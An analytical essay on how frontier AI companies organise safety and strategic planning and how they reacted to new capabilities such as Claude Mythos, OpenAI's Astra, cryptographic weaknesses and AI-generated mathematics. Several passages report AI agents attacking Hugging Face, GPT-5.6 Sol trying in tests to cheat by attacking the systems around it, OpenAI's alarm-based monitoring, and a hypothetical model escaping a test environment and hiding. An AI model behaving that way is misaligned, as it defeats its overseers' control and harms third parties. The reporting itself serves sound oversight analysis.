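In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and given subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added an OpenAI spokesperson's response of 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its earlier version and wrote that Scandinaro's removal as head was the only change. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published the denial.

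The two accounts agree that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects and that Scandinaro is no longer in charge overall. He has stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. Nobody has reported that any of the assessment work stopped.

The disagreement is over whether the subject leaders and their staff still form a team, and whether anything changed in July apart from the loss of its head. OpenAI's statement names the executive above the subject leaders but no new head of Preparedness. The statement is consistent with the company no longer having one person whose main job was to consider all the catastrophic risks of a new model together. Jain's job includes that, but also the rest of safety.

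OpenAI again gave one person a broad question in October, when Madry, who had left the company in May, returned at the request of Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. The two are to work on the pace of AI progress and how it should influence the company's strategy, which is almost exactly strategic planning for transformative capabilities. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) noted that neither man specified a formal position, so Madry has access to the chief scientist but no announced staff, budget or authority.

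### Products and computing power

During the same months OpenAI brought its product teams together under Greg Brockman, its president and a co-founder. In May 2026 he officially took over product strategy, which he had been running while Fidji Simo was on medical leave. He kept his responsibility for AI infrastructure, according to Mint. Thibault Sottiaux, who led work on the coding tool Codex, took charge of the core product team and of a planned "super app" that would combine Codex, ChatGPT and a web browser. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* quotes a memo in which Brockman set the goal of winning "across both consumer and enterprise". None of OpenAI's planning units has had comparable control over the company's resources.

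By August, Brockman was involved at every level of the company, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Within about a month, Simo had stepped down, and the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer had announced that they were leaving. Because commercial leaders were leaving too, a safety leader's departure in that period is weak evidence that OpenAI had singled out safety for cuts. However, OpenAI promptly appointed a new chief revenue officer and did not promptly appoint a new chief futurist.

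Earlier in the year Simo had told staff that the company could not afford to be "distracted by side quests", and Altman later gave the same instruction. The best-known side quest was Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January its downloads had fallen 45 per cent. In March OpenAI announced that it would close the app, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported. A spokesperson quoted in Futurism's *Slopped Out* explained the decision as "disciplined focus on where we apply that compute". Most experiments at a frontier developer need compute, or computing power, so whoever allocates it strongly influences what the company can learn and build.

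OpenAI can reallocate resources quickly. On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and redirected resources to improving ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). This delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents. Altman was responding to Google's Gemini 3, which had outperformed OpenAI's models on important benchmarks.

OpenAI researchers normally apply to top executives for computing "credits". Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that those not working on large language models increasingly had their requests refused or received too little to test their ideas, as The American Bazaar recounted. Chen replied that OpenAI remained committed to long-term foundational research. He argued that combining research with real products speeds up feedback and makes the science more rigorous, according to Dataconomy.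 Ten people may not be typical of a large company, and researchers everywhere want more computing power, but what OpenAI did next with Sora, and later with robotics, fits their account.

In November 2026 OpenAI dismantled its dedicated robotics team and moved the employees into research under Chen and applied work under Brockman. According to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, the company said that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could handle robotics tasks without a separate organisation. An Nvidia simulation study supported this claim: an agent based on Astra succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for leading specialised models. OpenAI reorganised because its general models had become good at something it had expected to need specialists for, although it was also under pressure to control its spending.

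These reorganisations show that a company like OpenAI can halt projects and move people within days when executives think the matter urgent, so it is hard to argue that such a company is too rigid to plan. In the cases above, the urgency came mostly from competition or cost. The code red also delayed work on autonomous agents, which someone worried about their dangers might have welcomed, but the delay was unrelated to those dangers.

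### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic moved in the other direction in March 2026, when it combined three research teams into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what the company's models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. The Institute was also starting work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads it as Head of Public Benefit.

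The Institute has an advantage over outside research centres because it can use information that only the builders of frontier models possess. Anthropic promised that the Institute would report candidly on what it learns, and that what it hears from workers, industries and communities would inform "how our company as a whole chooses to act". When it announced the Institute, Anthropic asked, among other questions, who in the world should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Answering that question early would be useful strategic planning, since a company that has to answer it during a crisis will probably do so less well.

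However, the announcement gave the Institute no formal authority to delay a release, move computing power or require executives to respond to its advice. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions about dangerous capabilities. Clark may have considerable influence because he is a co-founder, but a successor might not.

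The Institute is also less separate from the rest of Anthropic than its name suggests. The Frontier Red Team works directly with new models, and one of the founding hires, the economist Zoë Hitzig, joined to connect the economic research to model training and development. Separate units often learn about a capability late, and these links could solve that problem. The Institute has also promised candour, but the links do not settle whether it could publish a finding that embarrassed Anthropic or persuade the company to give up a profitable plan.

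### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Google created Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014, with its Google Brain team. In April 2025, Google DeepMind described two safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, reviews research and projects against the company's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of AGI and recommends precautions. The leaders of both councils hold other senior posts, so the councils let executives regularly consider long-term risks without creating a separate department.

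In August 2026 Google separated long-term strategy from the daily running of DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who had led the laboratory since it was founded, became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over model development, research and the Gemini app, and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way to let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI and work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". They did not mention either safety council.

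Hassabis has more standing than OpenAI's chief futurist had, because he founded the laboratory and works closely with Pichai. But he will advise on models and research while somebody else directs them. Three DeepMind engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) saw the change as a loss of independence from Google, and one said reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. Google disputed that power was shifting to its Californian headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

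Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the news did not mean much, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis's message supports this. He wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders "for a while". If so, the old organisation chart was misleading about who ran the laboratory, and the new titles partly corrected it.

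Meta has reorganised mostly to build faster. In May 2025 it split its AI staff into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which worked on its Llama models and on reasoning, multimedia and voice. FAIR, its long-standing research group, stayed outside both. The company hoped that smaller teams would speed up product development, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*. Within about two months Meta had moved this work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. In August 2025 it dissolved AGI Foundations and divided the Labs into four groups, one each for the most advanced models, longer-term research, products and infrastructure. In October it cut about 600 jobs from the Labs but spared the group that builds the most advanced models.

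Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. He promised a "humanist" superintelligence that would serve people and remain under their control, with medicine as an early priority. In March 2026 Microsoft put another executive in charge of Copilot, its AI assistant, which left Suleyman freer to concentrate on models.

AGI Foundations and the superintelligence teams were set up to build advanced AI, so their names are not evidence of a separate unit for studying its consequences. Their staff might plan for those consequences as part of the work, which would be embedded responsibility, or the company might simply have named the team after its most ambitious product.

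### Should the planners sit apart?

One argument for a separate unit is that it protects testers from the pressure to launch. A biologist who tests models inside a product team may share a manager and a deadline with the people who want to release those models, so reporting a serious problem means asking that manager to miss a target. A tester in a separate unit can report the same problem to someone with less at stake. Critics of OpenAI's July merger similarly argued that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

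Superalignment is a counterexample, because it had a famous leader and a public promise of resources but still could not get the computers it needed. A unit that relies on executives for its budget can form its own opinions, but the executives can ignore them with few consequences. To solve this, such a team would need resources that other managers could not take back, or a right to appeal to someone above them. Moving the team to another part of the company would not provide either.

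A separate unit may also see dangers that specialists miss because each looks at only one subject. Suppose a new model is somewhat better at hacking, at working for days without supervision and at AI research. Each specialist might correctly report that the model is still below the company's threshold in their field. But together, these improvements might let the model leave a test environment, stay hidden and improve the tools it used to escape, and no individual report would describe that risk. The Next Web made the general point about OpenAI's arrangement, saying that no single team had the whole picture.

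Specialists embedded in different teams can still report to a common manager, as OpenAI's do to Jain, or meet in a committee. This can give the company an overall view if the manager has the time and the mandate to look for combinations. A central team also has an overall view only if other teams recognise what matters and report it.

A named team also makes it easier to hold someone responsible, because regulators, journalists and employees can question its head about a decision. OpenAI has not said who decided in August to slow the development of its next model, and it identified Jain as the executive responsible for this work only after reports that Preparedness no longer existed. But a company could also publish the names and powers of embedded staff. Anthropic's policy gives specific duties to a Responsible Scaling Officer without requiring a large department around the post. A named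 head who lacks authority may be worse than none, because the executives who made a decision can let that person take the blame.

The main advantage of embedded responsibility is timing. Training a frontier model takes months, and people in the research team can test early versions while it is still easy to change the training data or postpone a feature. A separate unit may receive a nearly finished model with a launch date, when any objection will be hard to act on. Chen's memo cited this advantage. The Next Web added that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while embedded analysts work beside the engineers who can fix the problem.

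People close to the work can still miss what is important. Google's slowness to prioritise AI coding is a commercial example. An engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals concentrated on coding and agents. By the time people recognised the mistake, months had passed and catching up had become a political matter inside the company. Google had thousands of capable people near the work, but they were looking at the measures of success their managers had set. A group with a different brief might have asked about coding sooner, though asking might have had no effect.

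The best recent evidence for embedded responsibility is OpenAI's slowdown in August. A few days after reportedly breaking up its Preparedness team, the company found that a new model had reached a critical level of hacking ability and slowed the model's development. But this was an easy test in some respects. The thresholds that Preparedness worked with were still in force, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, so executives needed little persuading that hacking was dangerous. The episode is weaker evidence of how the new arrangement would handle an ambiguous warning about a subject that was not in the news.

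Separate units fail more visibly than planners embedded in product groups, so OpenAI's closed teams do not by themselves show that separate units don't work. Outsiders know that Superalignment went short of computing power because it was a distinct team with a public promise to compare against its budget. If OpenAI had spread the same researchers across ten product groups and given each of them too little computing power, there would have been no pledge to check and no closure to report, and the shortage would probably not have made the news.

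The better arrangement depends on what a company lacks. If its executives would change course once they understood a new capability, the company needs people near the models who can explain it to them early. If the executives understand the capability and prefer to launch anyway, the company needs someone independent with the power to stop them. OpenAI's treatment of Superalignment looks more like the second problem, since the leadership had publicly acknowledged what the team needed and then used the computing power elsewhere. A company can also combine the two arrangements, with testers in every research team and a small central group that reads all their results and can take a disagreement to the board. This would cost little compared with training a model, but it would work only if executives accepted that they would sometimes be overruled.

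### What organisation charts and job advertisements can show

An organisation chart can show that a safety leader has to go through the head of research to reach the chief executive, or that nobody is responsible for considering long-term effects, but not whether anyone takes the safety leader's advice. Superalignment had a prominent place on the chart but too little computing power. Madry seems to have been in the opposite position in October 2026, invited to help shape strategy but absent from the chart.

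Job advertisements add some numbers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, examined the open positions at leading developers in early March 2026:

| Share of open positions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
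| Helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The sales category includes technical jobs helping customers adopt AI. Sales had become the largest category of vacancies at both companies, which were preparing to sell much more AI to businesses. This does not show that either company was neglecting research or planning. The figures cover vacancies, not staff, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Research's share of vacancies can also fall without any cut in research hiring. If a company kept 50 research vacancies open while its total grew from 400 to 700, the share would fall from 12.5 to about 7 per cent.

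Planning jobs are especially hard to find in job listings because there are few of them. Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 openings in OpenAI's chip programme and put them at 3 per cent of its listings, implying a total of about 700. A new planning team the size of Mission Alignment would have added only 1 per cent, even if OpenAI had advertised every position. Companies may also fill planning jobs internally, as Anthropic mostly did when it built its Institute from existing teams. Google's sales organisation already distributes Gemini, so DeepMind's few sales vacancies do not mean it is less commercial than its rivals.

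Job advertisements reveal more about new products, because a company has to recruit for skills it lacks. OpenAI was advertising 15 jobs for a consumer device and seven in robotics. But these advertisements showed only what it intended at the time. Eight months later it dismantled the robotics team, after concluding that its general models could do much of the work.

Neither kind of record can show that a planning unit influenced a decision. To show that, an outsider would need to find a case in which the company followed the unit's advice even though a team with more money or a launch date to meet wanted something else.

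## What companies did when a new capability appeared

How a company responds to a surprising model it has built, even if it only carries on as usual, can reveal more about its planning than an organisation chart can. The useful facts about each episode are what the staff found, who decided what to do, what the company changed and how long the change lasted. For most of the episodes below, outsiders still don't know at least one of these facts, usually who made the decision.

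### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI had a language model, GPT-2, that could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible prose. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk, so it published a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

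OpenAI described the decision as an experiment. Dario Amodei, who then led research at OpenAI, and Jack Clark, who led policy, helped write the announcement, so research and policy staff had evidently both worked on it. Both men later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

In the meantime, OpenAI gave the unreleased versions to four university groups. One of them, at Cornell, asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and a version half its size scored 6.72, so withholding the full model achieved little once the smaller one was public. The company also reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had replicated the full model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

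Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 for publicity when it delayed the full release in 2019. The lack of misuse doesn't show who was right, because the delay may have prevented misuse or may have been unnecessary. The more lasting change was in how OpenAI released its later models. It offered GPT-3 in 2020 through a paid online service, which let it watch for abuse and cut off customers, and it did not publish the weights (the trained parameters) of another language model until August 2025. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sell access this way, so its caution in 2019 is hard to separate from its later business interests.

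### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Developers had already been paying to use closely related models for months, and OpenAI added a chat window and some training in conversation. Its staff expected modest interest, but the service had a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

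OpenAI handled the launch of ChatGPT almost entirely as a product release. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, said in 2024 that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter. OpenAI changed its plans only after ChatGPT succeeded, when it began selling subscriptions and became a consumer company as well as a laboratory.

Google had a comparable system earlier. Its researchers described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, and the company presented a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that two of the engineers involved had pressed Google to let the public use their work. Executives refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, and both engineers left to found a start-up. Two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders were still telling staff that errors would damage Google's reputation more than a small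 company's.

Google changed its position over the winter. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had moved teams onto AI products. In January 2023 it reported that the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had joined strategy meetings, and that Google planned more than 20 new products and faster safety reviews. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, and merged its two main AI laboratories in April.

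Google's response had every sign of strategic handling except notice to governments or affected parties. But Google had known roughly what its chatbots could do for almost three years. In December it learned that the public wanted one and that a competitor would supply it. A change of plan may therefore indicate when a company noticed a rival rather than when it noticed a capability. The change can also lead the company to take more risk.

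### Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026 Anthropic knew that a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better than its predecessors at attacking software. According to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*, the model scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws in real programs, against 66.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference was larger at the next stage of an attack, turning flaws into working exploits. Mythos did this for 72.4 per cent of the flaws it had identified, while earlier Claude models had consistently failed at this stage.

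On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would share Claude Mythos with selected partners through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. The eleven outside partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several security companies, which together make or support much of the software that attackers would want to break into. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called the restricted release a departure from how companies had released frontier models until then. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the developer Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's reason, that the software industry needed time to prepare.

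Anthropic also committed $100 million in credits for using the model, enough to buy 800 billion output tokens at list price, although supplying them would presumably cost Anthropic less than that. The credits put considerable computing power towards work that customers might not have paid for. But Anthropic used an ordinary sales channel too. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced on the same day that approved customers could use the model through Amazon's commercial cloud service.

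The programme grew to around 200 organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. Within weeks its members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. These discoveries protect people only once maintainers fix the flaws and users install the fixes.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. The company had previously restricted who could use the model, and now restricted what most users could get it to do. According to mythos.one, an unofficial site that collects Anthropic's statements, Fable 5's safeguards passed high-risk requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A second version, Mythos 5, lifted those safeguards in some fields for trusted partners.

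Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This fits the benchmark scores, which changed most strikingly for writing exploits. It fits less well with Anthropic's publicity, which emphasised the thousands of flaws that Mythos had found.

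By Epoch's estimate, other developers' models would be as good at writing exploits by about November 2026 if they kept to the trend. A permanent restriction would then have achieved little, because attackers could have used those models instead, but a head start of some months gave defenders a temporary advantage. The general release came after nine weeks, less than a third of the seven months. Anthropic could have waited longer, though the safeguards on Fable 5 may have preserved part of the advantage.

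Anthropic had no hacking threshold to apply, but someone with authority there agreed with staff such as Carlini that the company should hold the model back. The case is good evidence that a company can change course without having planned to. But Anthropic had also not published a test for when the restriction should end, so outsiders could not check whether it ended because the danger had fallen or because customers were waiting.

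### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI had a threshold for hacking, the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. In December 2025 the company wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach that level, as reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. In August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might qualify.

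Three posts that OpenAI published within 25 days let us reconstruct what it did in fairly good detail: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped running frontier models on its research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
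| 6 August | Concluded in the evening that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
| 7 August | Announced this, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said that its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and announced that it would soon release Astra |

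The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This stage is especially risky with a model that can hack, because the model may try thousands of ways to reach its goal while it has access to tools.

The threshold was more clearly responsible for the restrictions on Astra than for the two-week pause. In the August post, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. In September it said it had paused after the attack to make its training systems safer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, although the attack had made them more urgent.

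The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required a halt to development at the Critical level only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI listed new security controls on the same day that it announced the finding, and some training and testing of Astra continued under those controls. Fortune described the requirement as a commitment to pause development, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) more accurately reported a slowdown until the safeguards were in place.

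Still, the slowdown involved substantial sacrifices. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored. If the monitoring system raises a serious alarm, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. Otherwise, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, so research into making the models more capable had to wait longer.

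Later tests supported the initial alarm. Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when the computer's browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user administrator access on a hardened operating system. In one test it used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

OpenAI also had evidence that its safeguards had improved. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters to catch the rest. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and good behaviour in a simulation is limited evidence of how a model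 will behave elsewhere.

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) discussed the initial limits on Astra's hacking abilities in the context of OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public, which required both companies to reassure governments about danger and investors about growth. A short delay with a published explanation served both purposes, so either commercial or safety motives could explain it. If the safeguards had needed six months, the two motives would have led to different decisions.

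Whoever made the August decision, the finding led to changes within a day, which suggests that having a threshold helped. Staff who already have a definition of Critical and a list of required responses can spend the first evening assessing the evidence instead of debating whether it should matter.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages, payments and passwords private by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If AI finds a way to solve one of these problems, there may be no software error to fix, and everyone who uses the cryptographic method has to replace it. Even then, an eavesdropper who stored old messages might be able to read them. A company that discovers such a weakness has a harder problem than one whose model finds a flaw in a browser.

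Anthropic handled its first important discoveries much as academic cryptographers would. In July 2026 it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview, neither of which threatened a system in use. One worked against HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

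ITWeb reported that the attack on HAWK cut the estimated effort of breaking its smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and that HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme the next day from the American competition for new standards. The result was useful because it exposed the weakness before HAWK could be adopted as a standard. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, the cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world was already choosing replacements for its older cryptographic methods.

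While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

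Both companies had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, but they brought the move forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They were also adding safeguards to commercial and internal models to prevent the models from helping to develop new attacks.

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of German reporting, described a narrower request, under which only small, tightly defined teams would continue, in close coordination with the agency. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery.

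The companies did not announce a pause. The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took their statement to mean that the tests were continuing. OpenAI may have accepted part of the request. According to IRIB News' *هشدار NSA به اوپنایآی و آنتروپیک درباره تحقیقات رمزنگاری با هوش مصنوعی*, a Persian summary of American and British newspaper reports, OpenAI told its researchers to stop work that might break encryption and concentrated that work in smaller groups. This account is second-hand, but it is compatible with the companies' statement, which neither agreed to a pause nor ruled out limits on who does the research.

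The companies defended continued research by citing Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If an American company stops looking for weaknesses, a hostile government may find the same ones and keep them secret, and defenders won't know to replace the vulnerable method.

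The December findings give this argument some support. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately and within months of each other, so a third group with a similar model could probably do the same. But most such groups are still in the United States, and neither company has published enough for outsiders to judge how similar the two discoveries were.

Goldwasser's argument is also stronger against a complete pause than against the narrower request. A small team working with the agency could still find weaknesses and warn defenders, and fewer people would know how to exploit them. But the agency, which gains from being able to read other people's messages, would have more influence over which weaknesses the public hears about. Independent cryptographers would also have less chance to find mistakes or better replacements.

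In the same week, Anthropic published theoretical papers on lattices, the mathematics behind much of the new generation of cryptography, so it was not keeping every result in the field secret. It appears to have decided what to publish based on the harm publication could do, which takes more judgement than applying a single rule to every finding. This is one of the clearest recent cases of companies handling a new capability strategically, although nobody outside them can verify how promptly they made their reports.

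### Hundreds of results in mathematics

OpenAI's autumn results in mathematics came from a similar kind of ability but raised a different problem. *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 21 September, reports that an internal model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, the day it restarted the large run it had held back over safety, so the model may well have come from that run. The speed of progress surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how to prepare the field.

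OpenAI approached several leading mathematicians about forming an external board. The mathematicians instead created an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, are unpaid and, according to the group's website, have no power over any company's decisions.

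AGMAI collected more than 600 responses from mathematicians. Its first set of recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If companies will not stop, it recommends that they release important results quickly, disclose how they chose the problems and how many the model failed to solve, and put the papers in scholarly archives that no AI company controls. It also recommends that they help pay for the work of understanding the proofs, without directing it.

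OpenAI followed some of this advice. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, and disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express. Without that second figure, readers might think the model could solve almost anything. Many of the proofs came with versions that a computer could check. But OpenAI put the papers in its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It said it would continue testing its most advanced models on mathematics.

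Three more results followed on 26 October, and OpenAI tried a different way of publishing each. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts would have to turn into scientific understanding. OpenAI released the mathematical proof directly. For the computer science result, it published the proof and asked a group of experts to explain it. For the physics result, it let a group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross decide when to release the material. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reported that OpenAI would claim no academic credit, and the experts would get credit for their own explanations.

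One day earlier, the mathematicians' group had advised companies not to choose who sees results first. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* gave the group's reasons as unequal access, biased selection, and the danger that a company would use the reputation of the experts it chose. OpenAI had too little time to redesign the release, so going ahead with it is weak evidence that the company ignored the advice. The computer scientists, aware of the problem, stressed that taking part did not certify the result, and they worked without pay or a secrecy agreement, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*.

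The physics release went worst. The group kept the material private for about a month, then published all 1,147 pages after complaints. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, called the episode a publicity stunt. OpenAI had announced a "completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles and forces, but Woit objected that the construction had no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. Nobody outside the group could properly make this objection until the group published the mathematics, although OpenAI had already described the result publicly.

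OpenAI mainly changed how it published its results, rather than its plans. It told mathematicians what was coming, asked for their advice and altered its releases in response. This was more considerate than issuing a press release, and it is evidence of one sign of strategic handling. But OpenAI changed little else that outsiders can observe. It kept testing the models after mathematicians had asked it to stop, and the alterations mostly concerned where the papers went, who explained them and who got the credit.

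That judgement is less certain because OpenAI kept the model itself internal, and wrote in September that it was still working out how to deploy the model's mathematical abilities more broadly. It may have been worried about codebreaking, which depends on the same kind of mathematics, or it may simply not have had a finished product. If codebreaking was the reason, the public papers were only part of a more serious plan.

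### Capabilities that leave fewer traces

These episodes are a biased sample. Each became well known because a company announced something unusual, a rival reacted or a newspaper found out. When a company quietly handles a new capability as a product, it publishes little more than a line in a feature list and perhaps a higher benchmark score. A researcher who relies on famous cases will therefore overestimate how often developers treat new capabilities as strategic and change their plans.

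Two cases at OpenAI attracted far less attention than Glasswing. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in a hacking exercise in August 2025, and that by November a newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 76 per cent. This was a larger gain in percentage points than Mythos made on CyberGym, though the tests are not comparable. OpenAI prepared for the next risk level and kept releasing models. It had responded similarly to advances in biology, warning in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High risk level and releasing ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High, in July. Stronger safeguards may have been the right response in both cases.

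Those cases are visible largely because OpenAI had a threshold for each subject and had to compare its models with that threshold. An ability without a threshold can grow unnoticed. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so under that version a model could have become far better at changing people's minds without triggering a formal decision. A fairer study would begin with every large improvement in a fixed set of tests, whether or not the company drew attention to it, and then check whether the company changed its plans. It would still miss abilities that developers tested only in private.

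The table uses five signs throughout: (1) different access or dates, (2) a decision above the product team, (3) reassigned staff or computing power, (4) notice to governments or affected parties, and (5) a revised longer-term plan.

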